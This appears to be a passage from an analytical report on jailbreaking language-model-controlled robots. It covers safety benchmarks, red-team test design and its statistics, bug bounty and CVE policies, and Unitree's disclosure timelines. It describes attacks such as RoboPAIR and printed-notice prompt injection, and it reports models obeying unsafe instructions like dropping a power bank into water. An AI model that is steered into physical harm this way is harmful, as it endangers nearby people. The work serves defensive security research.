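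Many jailbreaks would be harmless on a robot that stops near people. In this design, though, the language model that takes instructions from people also decides when to call the stop, so the stop is not an independent safety layer, and an attacker might be able to prompt the model not to call it. Repeating Yeke and colleagues' RoboPAIR test on ER 2 would show whether better scores on ordinary safety instructions also bring more resistance to attack. They might not, because nobody was attacking the model in the tests that produced those scores.

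Google also introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human for help when uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a jailbreak attacks than knowledge about hot coffee is. Google presents the details in a separate safety report, so the cards may not contain all of Google's evidence.

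ASIMOV-Agentic also has gaps. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a November review, lists it as covering decisions under uncertainty and under limits on payload and reach. The list doesn't include faults that occur at a set moment or sudden changes in the surroundings. The review also finds that existing benchmarks don't measure how quickly a complete robot responds to danger. Li and colleagues likewise list standardised evaluation among the open problems for models that output movements directly.

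These documents are modest evidence that Google takes jailbreaks seriously, and better evidence that its planner makes fewer ordinary mistakes. They provide little evidence for either side in the dispute over real attacks, because a company could report good policy compliance and mention red-teaming whether its robot was robust or fragile.

### Other manufacturers

A test of Google's ER 2 model can't show how safe a particular robot is, because another company usually makes the robot. In a demonstration that Hansen and Xu describe, ER 2 controls Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and has it fetch popcorn. Neither a test of ER 2 alone nor a test of Spot under its usual controls would show how the model and Spot's own protective functions work together. Google's terms forbid using ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. Whoever combines the model and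 robot for customers would therefore have to test them together.

Utomo compared how well different companies' robots do their jobs, looking for published success rates on individual tasks, and found absolute rates only from Google. Figure and Tesla had published none, and Unitree had released a model without any evaluation. These findings concern competence at tasks like picking up an object from the floor, so they don't show whether Figure, Tesla or Unitree did or published any adversarial testing. The comparison doesn't cover 1X, Agility, Boston Dynamics or NVIDIA.

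Red-teaming results from 1X and Agility would be especially informative because the companies sell to different customers. Eide and Holt note that 1X is shipping NEO, a humanoid for the home, and that Agility reports commercial use of its robot Digit in logistics. Guests and children can talk to a robot in a living room, while a warehouse operator can more easily restrict who gives the orders. Even if red-team tests had the same success rate on both robots, the number of jailbreak attempts in practice could be quite different.

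Companies may know things about their robots that outsiders don't. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned its leaders that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

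The allegations in the case concern the force of Figure's robot and the company's reaction to warnings. Even if they were all true, they would not show that anyone can jailbreak the robot. They do bear on whether a robot that moves badly causes harm, for which there is little evidence. Impact measurements produced in court could help fill that gap whichever side won.

### The contest at DEF CON

VicOne's contest at DEF CON in August 2026 produced figures that readers could mistake for a red-team result. VicOne (2026) reports that 16 teams recorded 25 successful solves. At least one team solved every core challenge except an advanced one about cryptography and built-in software. Somebody probably solved a prompt-injection challenge, since prompt injection was one of the contest's six areas, but VicOne doesn't break down the 25 solves by area.

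The competitors attacked simulated copies of two small robots, the Reachy Mini Lite and the LeKiwi, which has wheels and an arm. VicOne said before the event that each team would have its own simulation so that nobody would expose a live robot to unsafe conditions. According to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026), the event also included the real robots for hands-on research, but the published total is for the contest.

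We can't calculate an attack success rate from 25 solves without the number of attempts, and the rate would also depend on how hard the organisers had made the puzzles. Organisers normally build in weaknesses that a good team can find in a weekend, because a contest fails if nobody solves anything, whereas a manufacturer tries to remove such weaknesses. The results show that security researchers can use a digital flaw to change a simulated robot's behaviour, but few people on either side would have doubted that.

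VicOne also had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organised the robot-hacking area of the conference. The results appeared in the announcement of a free VicOne tool that runs attack scenarios in NVIDIA's robot simulator. The tool may well help manufacturers find problems early, but its release is not a test by NVIDIA or any robot maker.

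### A decisive product test

The independent test with dummies described earlier would compare several commercial robots. A manufacturer can go further with its own product, provided it gives up some control over the test. It would need to meet these conditions:

1. The testers take the robot from ordinary stock and use the factory settings. They record the software version, including the version of any model in the cloud.
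2. The manufacturer states what access each attacker has. Visitors might get their voices and printed signs, while a separate group gets the owner's app.
3. Each attacker has a fixed budget, such as two days of preparation with any AI tools they like and then 100 attempts on the robot.
4. Success is a physical event that the testers define in advance, such as crossing a threshold or hitting a dummy above a set force.
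5. The main result comes from trials with all safety layers on. Trials with layers off serve to explain it.
6. Outside judges score the videos and sensor data without knowing whether the person in front of the robot was attacking it or making a plain request.
7. After a fix, new attackers repeat the test.

The plain requests matter because models can fail to refuse unsafe instructions even without a jailbreak. Leet and colleagues used their framework to put six recent language models in control of a two-armed robot, and gave each model four plainly unsafe instructions, 20 times each. The instructions were to stab a doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver into a toaster, and drop a lithium power bank into a pot of water. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused to stab the doll in most trials. None of the six refused any of the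 other instructions more than once in 20 trials.

No jailbreak was involved, so if a manufacturer reported a 95% attack success rate on the toaster task, the attack might have contributed nothing. The doll task is a better test because the model refused it, which left a refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. Some of the other failures may have happened because the model didn't recognize the object. The instruction called the power bank a "black brick", and a model that saw only a brick had no reason to object. The result still gives some reason to doubt that refusals learned in chat carry over to a kitchen.

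The test also used general models on a laboratory robot rather than a product, but it shows that physical testing has become fairly quick. Each additional model took 3 to 8 hours to test, apparently for 80 trials.

Testing a fix requires new attackers, because the old prompts are the easiest to block. It also requires many attempts. If the attack success rate was 10% before the fix and 5% afterwards, testers would need about 430 attempts before and 430 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 50 attempts each time, a useless fix could easily appear effective by chance.

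Model updates also change what the robot can do. On Leet and colleagues' manipulation tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack that failed because the robot dropped the knife may succeed after an update that makes the robot better at handling objects, even if the robot is no easier to jailbreak.

### How many failed attacks are enough

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tests an academic guardrail called RuleGraph and reports an attack success rate of 0% on 70 cases. RuleGraph also completed all 40 safe instructions, so it didn't reach 0% by refusing everything. By the zero-event bound, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 4%. A simpler method let through 2 of the 70 attacks. A guardrail with a true attack success rate of 3% would score 0% on 70 independent cases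 about 12% of the time (0.97⁷⁰), so these results alone don't establish which method is better.

By the same bound, a manufacturer needs about 300 failed attacks in a row to claim an attack success rate below 1%. A rate that low is reassuring against casual attackers. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, cutting the rate from 90% to 1% would lower the expected number of harmful events from 0.9 a year to 0.01, or one per century.

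Someone determined to succeed will try more than once, though. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A test result that supports a sceptic who has pranks in mind may therefore fail to reassure someone worried about a stalker.

To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Showing this would take around 5,800 failed attacks in a row. At the speed of Leet and colleagues' tests, that would take 220 to 580 hours of robot time. This is too much for most university laboratories, but a company could run ten robots at once and finish in a few days. Tests with people speaking to the robot and dummies that need resetting would take longer.

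The 63% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and one person's attempts rarely are. Repeating a useless sentence 100 times hardly improves an attacker's chance of success, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than 63%.

Counting attackers instead of attempts avoids this problem. If 60 people each make 100 attempts and none succeeds, the zero-event bound puts the chance that such a person succeeds within 100 attempts at about 5% or less. The total of 6,000 attempts is almost the same as before, but the result no longer depends on how correlated one person's attempts are. The 60 people would have to work separately and resemble the attackers the manufacturer is worried about. Sixty employees with the same training would count as fewer than 60 separate attackers.

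If several manufacturers got results like this with all safety layers on, there would be much less reason to think visitors pose a present danger, at least for those products. It would be hard to argue that the danger is confined to the laboratory if a fifth of the visitors got the robot to strike a damaging blow.

### Selective publication

Companies decide which of their tests to publish, and this can spoil even a well-designed one. Suppose a company tests a guardrail with a true attack success rate of 3% ten times, on 70 fresh cases each time, and publishes only the best result. The chance that at least one of the ten tests shows a perfect zero is about 72%:

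1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 72%

Selection makes a published zero weaker evidence that a guardrail is robust. If a truly robust guardrail always scores zero, a zero from a single test that the company had to publish regardless of the result would favour "robust" over "3%" by a likelihood ratio of about 8. If the zero is the best of ten results, the ratio drops to about 1.4, and readers learn almost nothing. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers test early versions, fix what they find and report the last round, which is how development is supposed to work. To account for this, readers only need to know how many rounds there were.

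If manufacturers registered their red-teaming tests in advance, everyone could see when a result was overdue or when a company had changed its definition of success halfway through. Before each test, the manufacturer would deposit a plan with an outside body, giving the robot, software version, access, budget, number of attempts, definition of success and publication date. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

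The plan needn't reveal any attack prompts. The company could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it, and show the prompts to the judges in private. Eide and Holt propose something similar for robot certificates. They concede that a fingerprint proves only that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since, not that the test was any good.

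Registration also has loopholes. A company can run private trials until it knows the robot will pass, and only then register the official test. It can also choose weak attackers or a task the robot can hardly perform. Outside judges could reduce the second problem by choosing the attackers and tasks. Private trials are harder to prevent, but they have a benefit, since a company that keeps fixing its robot until it is confident of passing a hard test has probably made the robot safer. The company should still publish how many rounds of testing and fixing it took and the date of every later software update.

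## What bug bounties and vulnerability databases record

A manufacturer that keeps its own test results private may still run a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws. A vulnerability database is a public list of flaws that people have already found. Both could contain reports of jailbroken robots, but companies wrote most of the rules for reporting flaws with faulty software in mind, and a jailbroken robot can be hard to fit under them.

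### From report to payment

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, publishes detailed rules for its bounty. A report goes through these steps:

1. The researcher names the affected product and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and supplies a proof of concept, meaning working code or a recording that shows the attack succeeding.
2. DJI checks whether the report is in scope. It refuses reports about discontinued products and rejects purely theoretical attacks without a full review.
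3. DJI's security team tries to reproduce the flaw.
4. The team grades it by how easy it is to exploit, how many products and users it affects, and how much damage it could do to data and services.
5. DJI pays at least 350 yuan (about $50) to the first person to report a valid flaw, unless the company already knew about it.
6. The researcher may publish only with DJI's written permission, and no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

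DJI ignores what researchers spent on equipment when it sets the reward. That hardly matters for finding flaws in a phone app, but showing that a jailbroken humanoid can hurt people requires a humanoid, and the one at GEEKCon cost about 100,000 yuan.

The *Bug Bounty Program* of FJDynamics, another machine maker, likewise requires a non-disclosure agreement before payment. A company with such a rule could pay for a report of a robot jailbreak and fix the flaw without the public learning of it.

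### How a flaw gets a CVE number

A flaw can receive a CVE number without earning a bounty. The CVE programme authorises many organisations to issue numbers, including Microsoft, Oracle and GitHub, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). VicOne, the security company behind the DEF CON robot contest, also issues them. Under VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, its laboratory receives a report, reproduces the flaw, reserves a number, works with the manufacturer on a fix and then publishes an advisory.

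Someone other than the manufacturer can issue a vulnerability's CVE number. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record in the American government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker can alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots will still accept them as genuine. The group Austin Hackers Anonymous issued that number.

A record typically gives the product, a short description and the type of weakness. Some also have a field for exploitation. In GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025), about the phone app for ECOVACS robots, this field is marked "poc", which means that a proof of concept existed but the assessor knew of no attacks. The exploitation field is more useful than the number of records for judging whether real attacks happen.

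### Why a jailbreak is hard to file

TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes CVE-2026-8153, an ordinary flaw in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms. An attacker who could reach one network port could run commands on the robot without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and affected every version before 5.25.1. Customers could fix it by installing that version.

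Promptfoo's *Robotic LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on language models, covers RoboPAIR, the automated attack from 2024. The entry has an internal number rather than a CVE number. The affected systems include any that use a language model for high-level control of a robot, but the entry gives no version numbers or severity rating. It recommends six general measures, such as filtering prompts and fitting emergency stops, rather than a single patch. Promptfoo notes that it has no record of anyone independently reproducing the result.

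A jailbreak is harder to reproduce than the Universal Robots flaw. The faulty software should accept the same malicious command every time, but a language model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and obey it on the next. If a jailbreak works in 20% of attempts and a reviewer tries it five times, all five will fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). ECOVACS (2024) puts reports that its staff can't reproduce in its lowest category, "informational".

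OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of one type of attack on its products only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An attack with a true success rate of 20% has only about a 3% chance of working in five or more of ten trials. But someone who tries it ten times on a real robot has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A threshold like this makes sense for a company sorting through thousands of reports, but it excludes some attacks that a patient person could use.

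Another difficulty is that the person using the jailbreak may already control the robot. ECOVACS also treats a flaw as informational if exploiting it requires permissions that would achieve the same effect by themselves. For example, an owner who jailbreaks a robot vacuum to drive it at a pet could have steered it there with the app. The rule is reasonable for simple orders such as "walk forward", but less so if the jailbreak gets the model to plan something the owner couldn't easily do by hand, or if a guest gives the order.

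Physical harm doesn't fit neatly into the severity scales either. DJI grades flaws by their effect on the confidentiality of data, the integrity of systems and the availability of services. The most serious device flaws on ECOVACS's scale include remote control of the robot combined with theft of private data, large financial losses, and permanent damage to the device. Neither company lists injury in its criteria. A reviewer could count a robot hitting someone as a failure of integrity, but would have little guidance on how serious to rate it.

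### Who owns the flaw?

A robot maker often rents its language model from another company. If the delivery robot in the earlier example obeys a cleverly worded order to enter the chemistry laboratory, its manufacturer may regard that as a fault in the supplier's model. DJI normally excludes flaws in third-party components unless the researcher can show a working attack on DJI's own system. ECOVACS usually treats third-party flaws that also affect other companies' devices as informational, though it may assess serious ones separately.

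AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) comes closest to inviting reports of robot jailbreaks. The policy, which the humanoid robot maker released in September, explicitly covers control algorithms and AI models. But it excludes third-party services that AgiBot doesn't operate, so coverage could depend on whether the model runs on the robot or in another company's cloud.

The supplier may also reject the report. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse that doesn't qualify as an ordinary security flaw. The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. It accepts reports of third-party prompt injection that makes a victim's AI agent do something harmful or leak data, and the 50% threshold applies to these reports. But OpenAI's examples are its own agent products, such as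 ChatGPT Agent, so it isn't clear that the program covers another company's robot dog that uses an OpenAI model.

OpenAI may also consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy. A recording of a jailbroken robot striking a dummy could meet the first condition, but the researcher would also need to propose a more concrete remedy than better training. Google and Anthropic set their own rules, so OpenAI's policy doesn't determine how either would treat a robot running Gemini or Claude.

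The robot maker Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting* invites reports of cybersecurity flaws but offers no payment and forbids research that may endanger people. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, from another robot maker, UBTECH, offers no permanent bounty. The company credits a researcher only if it changes code or configuration in response to the report. That might include rewriting a system prompt but not a supplier retraining its model.

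Written rules from Unitree are harder to find. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* says that in 2025 the company discussed a possible bounty with researchers but set up only a security e-mail address. By 2026 the UniBLEed flaws in the G1 had earned their finder $6,700 in bounties, but those were conventional flaws, so the payment doesn't show what a jailbreak would earn.

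The last column below is an inference from the written rules, since none of the policies mentions a jailbroken robot by name:

| Organisation | Does it pay? | Rule that matters most | Would it take the report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DJI | Yes | Third-party flaws need a working attack on DJI's own system | Possibly, with a physical demonstration |
| ECOVACS | Sometimes | Attacks that add nothing to existing permissions are informational | Probably not from an owner; perhaps if a stranger can do it |
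| AgiBot | No payment stated | AI models are in scope, outside services are not | Probably, if AgiBot runs the model |
| Boston Dynamics | No | The report must concern cybersecurity in its own product | Unclear |
| UBTECH | No permanent bounty | Credit requires a change to code or configuration | Possibly |
| OpenAI | Yes | Jailbreaks are out, but some prompt injection is in | Case by case |
| VicOne | Issues CVE numbers | AI that controls physical behaviour is in scope | Probably, if the flaw is reproducible |

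A bug bounty program is more likely to accept a report about a stranger's taped-up notice than one about an employee's jailbreak, because the stranger clearly gains something he wasn't entitled to. If an employee jailbreaks the robot, its maker could say the supplier is responsible, and the supplier could reject the report because its program excludes jailbreaks. Both companies would be following their own rules, and neither would count the report in its figures.

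### The robot database of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, launched an open database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
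| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could have serious physical safety effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 897 flaws attackable from a distance are weak evidence about robots, because only 255 of the 1,134 records are specific to robots. At least 642 of the 897 must therefore be in something else. The 167 robot flaws that need no login are better evidence. They support the sceptics, because they suggest that an attacker who can reach a robot's network often has an easier method than jailbreaking its language model.

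The physical-safety figure is the group's judgement of what the flaws could do, and the group stresses that it isn't a count of attacks. The figure for fixes may be too low, because a manufacturer may have fixed a flaw without publicly confirming it. For AI software, 90% of flaws had a publicly confirmed fix.

VicOne, whose researchers organised the group's area at DEF CON, also helped build the database, so it can find a flaw, give it a CVE number and help count it. This is not improper, but an outside check of the safety ratings would be useful.

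The published analysis gives no count of flaws that involve the language channel. Individual CVE records give some idea of what usually gets filed. CVELogic's *unitree CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* had ten records for Unitree by June 2026, including one that lets an attacker run programs on a Go2 used with its Android app. Here are eight records for robots and their apps:

| Record | Product | What an attacker can do |
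| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2020-10270 | MiR mobile robots | Take control remotely through the maker's own interface |
| CVE-2024-52329 | ECOVACS phone app | Read or change the app's traffic and obtain login tokens |
| CVE-2026-1442 | Unitree robots | Alter a firmware update that the robot will trust |
| CVE-2026-27510 | Unitree Go2 | Run programs on the robot |
| CVE-2026-8153 | Universal Robots arms | Run commands without logging in |
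| CVE-2026-12989 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Watch through the cameras and steer the robot |
| CVE-2026-12990 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Join an operator's session unnoticed |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Cut off the operator |

None of the eight vulnerabilities requires an attacker to persuade a language model to do anything. They aren't a random sample, so this doesn't show that the whole database has no vulnerabilities that do.

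A proper count would involve reading all 255 robot records and the entries for AI software, where a prompt-injection flaw in a robot's planner might appear. The reader would have to look beyond each flaw's official category. At GEEKCon, for example, the researchers began with a spoken command and ended with control of the robot's operating system. A record of a flaw like that could describe the operating system control without mentioning the spoken command.

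Even the method of access is hard to classify for a spoken order. The database separates attacks made over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth, from those that require touching the hardware, of which it has only eight. An order shouted across a room doesn't clearly fit either group because it involves neither a network nor physical contact.

### The older Robot Vulnerability Database

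Víctor Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, made an earlier attempt to list robot flaws. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented it before anyone sold robots that took orders through a modern language model, so the absence of robot jailbreaks from the original collection is not evidence for or against the threat.

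Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* reports that the database had more than 280 flaws at launch. It also reports 236 security weaknesses in ROS 2, the open-source robot software. If the total included all 236, ROS 2 accounted for more than four-fifths of it. Alias Robotics had contributed to ROS 2 and committed staff to recording its flaws. The database also accepted weaknesses, which could be much less serious than a flaw an attacker can use.

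People in robotics disagreed about whether they needed a vulnerability database separate from CVE. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, a supporter pointed out that CVE entries then left out risk, impact and details of the fix, all of which a robot engineer would want. Joe, another participant, preferred CVE and said it lacked robot entries because people hadn't submitted them. He mentioned three CVE numbers his team had obtained that year for robot software.

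Joe's explanation still holds up well. Alias Robotics can also issue CVE numbers, and it issued the one for the MiR robots in 2020. But the current copy of GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) shows no records from Alias in the previous 180 days. MiR's robots and their competitors almost certainly still have flaws. The company's researchers may have put their time into papers and AI tools, or published through someone else.

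### Why the counts don't measure attacks

A few people can change these numbers considerably in a few weeks. The security company IOActive (2026) recalls that one project in 2017 found nearly 50 flaws in just over a dozen robots. The AI-assisted study of a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner found 38 in about seven hours. The numbers also depend on which robots researchers can get. According to IEEE RAS, researchers focus on Unitree partly because its robots are available and affordable, so a longer list of Unitree flaws doesn't mean that its robots are less secure than a rival's.

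Counts depend just as much on what qualifies for inclusion. In August, VicOne counted more than 20 incidents and disclosures over 18 months, while the database it helped build had 255 robot records by November. The difference comes from the periods and kinds of record each count covers, not from a tenfold rise in attacks that autumn.

AI tools have made the comparison over time even harder. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws that AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. These are conventional flaws, so the growth may make jailbreaks look rarer even if people try them just as often. Meanwhile, Clubic notes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team.

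For ordinary software, the security company VulnCheck separately counts the flaws that attackers use, and puts them at about 1.4% of the total, according to figures cited by Clubic. It also runs decoy systems to record attacks. One recorded an attempt against a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the controller's flaws appeared in the American database. There is no comparable network of decoy robots, in hotel lobbies for example, to record jailbreak attempts.

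Even a count of exploited flaws is weak evidence when the group of robot flaws is small. *open_robotics Vulnerabilities* lists eight CVE records for Open Robotics since 2024. All eight have public attack code, but none is in the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws. At a rate of 1.4%, a group of eight would contain no exploited flaw about 89% of the time (0.986⁸), so the zero is not evidence that attackers avoid robots.

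### Bounty figures that would help

Companies that run bug bounties could publish better evidence without revealing any prompts. Each year they could report how many robot jailbreaks they received, reproduced on hardware, fixed and paid for. They should also report how many they rejected as out of scope, and separate jailbreaks by users from prompt injections by strangers.

Suppose a company receives 100 reports of robot jailbreaks. It rejects 40 as out of scope and tests the other 60. In 30 of those tests, the model issues a command for the forbidden action, and in 12 of these the robot carries it out with its safety layers on. The company fixes nine and pays for six. If it published only the six payments, readers would not learn about the other six attacks that worked on the robot or the 40 reports that nobody tested.

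The 12 out of 30 would also be a rough estimate of executability, the share of forbidden orders that a robot can carry out. That estimate would probably be too high for attacks in general, because researchers tend to submit their best ones.

If several companies reproduced dozens of these attacks from different researchers, it would be hard to maintain that jailbreaks work only on laboratory systems. The sceptics' case would be stronger if a company lent out robots for testing, offered as much for a damaging blow ordered by voice as for a network takeover, and still received, say, 80 valid network reports and no valid jailbreaks. That would suggest that jailbreaks are harder, at least for bounty hunters. Many of them know more about networks than about persuading a model, so the company should also report how many people seriously tried voice attacks.

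None of these figures would show how often strangers attack robots in use, because bounty hunters work on their own machines with permission. DJI's policy of paying for "security intelligence" could help fill that gap. The company pays at least 500 yuan for valid information, and more if it reveals significant threat activity or the operations of an attacker group. If robot makers offered the same for evidence that someone had tried to jailbreak a customer's robot, hotel staff and care-home managers would have a reason to report attempts that are now not reported outside the building.

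## How manufacturers respond to disclosed flaws

When a researcher reports a flaw, the company's response, such as paying a bounty, could be useful evidence of how dangerous the flaw is. The company's engineers know the product better than outsiders do. But companies also react to deadlines, bad press and repair bills, and outsiders can't easily tell what prompted a particular response.

### Five steps outsiders can check

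Suppose a visitor finds that a printed notice can send the delivery robot into the chemistry laboratory, and privately reports this to the robot's maker. A complete response would have five steps:

1. Acknowledgement is a dated reply confirming that the company has received the report. It shows that somebody reads the messages, but little else, since a company can send such replies automatically.
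2. Reproduction means that the company's own staff make the attack work on their own robot. This takes engineers' time, and it gives the company good reason to believe that the attack is possible. It doesn't show that the company expects anyone to use it.
3. A fix is a change to the robot, its software or its cloud service that is meant to stop the attack. It suggests that the company thinks the flaw is worth the cost of the repair, but that cost may be tiny. Adding a sentence to the delivery robot's system prompt might take ten minutes, whereas fitting a sensor that keeps the robot out of the laboratory could take months.
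4. A public advisory tells customers which versions have the flaw and which version removes it. Admitting a fault in public is a stronger sign of concern than a quiet update, unless the law or a researcher's deadline left the company little choice. An advisory from somebody else reveals nothing about the manufacturer's view.
5. In an independent retest, someone outside the company repeats the attack on the repaired product. This shows whether the fix works. A company that invites the finder to try again probably cares about the answer, though it may also want a good quotation for its website.

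Retesting a jailbreak takes more attempts than retesting an ordinary software flaw, because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. A jailbreak that worked one time in five will fail 14 times in a row about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴) even if nothing has changed. A tester therefore needs at least 14 failures in a row to be reasonably sure that anything has changed, and those attempts test only the old wording.

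### What the makers of jailbroken robots could have fixed

Robey and colleagues shared their findings and a draft of the paper with leading AI companies before publishing their 2024 jailbreaks. They also shared them with NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree, which made the robots. Their disclosure statement doesn't describe any replies. Discussions with the researchers would count as acknowledgement, but they wouldn't show whether a company had reproduced the attack or changed a product.

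The three companies also had different things to fix. NVIDIA's open-source driving model had produced only written plans, and the planner on Clearpath's vehicle came from an academic laboratory, so there may have been nothing in Clearpath's own product to repair. Only Unitree was selling the feature that failed. If NVIDIA and Clearpath had done nothing, we could infer almost nothing from that about how seriously they took robot jailbreaks.

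Unitree could have responded in several ways, each leaving different evidence. It could have removed the switch for obstacle avoidance from the list of functions that the model can call. Researchers could check this by extracting the system prompt again, as they did in 2024. Unitree could also have added a filter or moved to a newer language model. But companies replace models for many reasons, including price, so a new model in the Go2 would not show that Unitree was worried about jailbreaks, even if the old prompts stopped working.

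The researchers hoped for more than a patch from one company. They argued that publishing attacks on chatbots had led directly to better defences for chatbots, and that the same openness was the quickest way to protect robots. Robey's blog post about the work, *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, likewise calls strong attacks a requirement for designing robust defences. Some of the same researchers went on to develop one such defence, the guardrail RoboGuard. This shows that the researchers took the problem seriously, but not what the manufacturers thought of it.

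For several later attacks, it is unclear who should have received the report. *BadRobot* and Blindfold attacked robotic arms through control systems built for the experiments around a general language model. The arm's manufacturer could reasonably reply that its product had done what the software ordered. The model's supplier could fix more, but a supplier whose bounty excludes jailbreaks may not treat a jailbreak as a flaw. CHAI's misleading signs raise the same problem, because they exploit how a general model reads a picture.

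Unitree is the obvious company to notify about the attacks on its humanoids at the end of 2025. However, it could stop the takeover that Qu and colleagues achieved, yet leave the model just as easy to persuade. An advisory that marked the problem as fixed would then show that Unitree took the takeover seriously, but not whether it worried about a visitor who merely talks the robot into walking somewhere.

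### Unitree and UniPwn in 2025

Researchers have documented Unitree's responses to conventional flaws much better. The company has received several serious reports since spring 2025, and its behaviour has changed noticeably in that time.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre gave the name UniPwn to a flaw in the wireless setup of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could pass the attack to others nearby.

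BeyondMachines dates the start of the disclosure to April 2025 in one place and 14 May in another. The researchers tried to reach Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous e-mail addresses. Unitree discussed a possible bug bounty with them, but took two weeks to create an address for security reports and then showed little interest in the flaw. According to IEEE RAS, the researchers published on 20 September, which was 129 days after 14 May. BeyondMachines describes the flaw as still open that day.

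Publishing in these circumstances is normal. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) explains that the manufacturer ideally fixes a flaw before the details come out, but if it doesn't act, publication at least warns owners and can point them to workarounds. A CVE record followed six days later. GCVE (2025) marks it "poc", as it does the ECOVACS app, meaning that the flaw has been demonstrated but no attacks are known.

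The researchers' statements about Unitree's behaviour don't fully agree. PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* quotes them complaining that Unitree provided no acknowledgement or timetable for a repair, but also saying that they were working with the company. The discussion of a bounty suggests that somebody at Unitree had read the report. "No useful response" is probably a fairer description than "no response".

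Another team had a similar experience that year. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser*, reports that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues contacted Unitree about their findings on the G1 and that the company stopped replying after an initial exchange.

### The Go2 flaws of February 2026

On 29 October 2025, less than six weeks after UniPwn became public, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme wrote to Unitree about a new flaw in the Go2. He had found it with a colleague, Ruikai. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, gives an unusually full timeline:

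| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 October 2025 | Laflamme asks Unitree how to report a flaw |
| 30 October | Unitree replies and asks for a check on newer firmware; the first attack fails there, but the pair find a second that works |
| 3 November | The pair submit evidence for the second flaw |
| 10 November | Unitree reproduces the first flaw |
| 18 November | Unitree reproduces the second |
| 19 November | Unitree opens an official security response centre |
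| 30 December | The pair give notice that they intend to publish; Unitree says it has fixed one flaw and is working on the other |
| 20 February 2026 | The pair obtain two CVE numbers and tell Unitree the publication date |
| 24 February | Unitree releases firmware V1.1.13, which is meant to fix the second flaw |
| 27 February | The pair publish |

Both flaws let an attacker run programs on the robot with full administrator rights. The first, CVE-2026-27509, required no login, and the second, CVE-2026-27510, worked through the Android app. The entry for 30 December uses the second number for both flaws. This is presumably a mistake, because Unitree released the fix for the second flaw only in February. The two researchers didn't retest the fix that Unitree claimed in December.

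Laflamme praises Unitree's security staff as prompt and respectful, though he thinks the company needs more of them. The pair had shared the technical report only with Unitree, but in early November someone passed it on, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the link on X without knowing the report was private. Laflamme believes the post was an honest mistake, but says the researcher should never have had the link. A leak like this could discourage the next person who finds a flaw from sending Unitree a detailed report.

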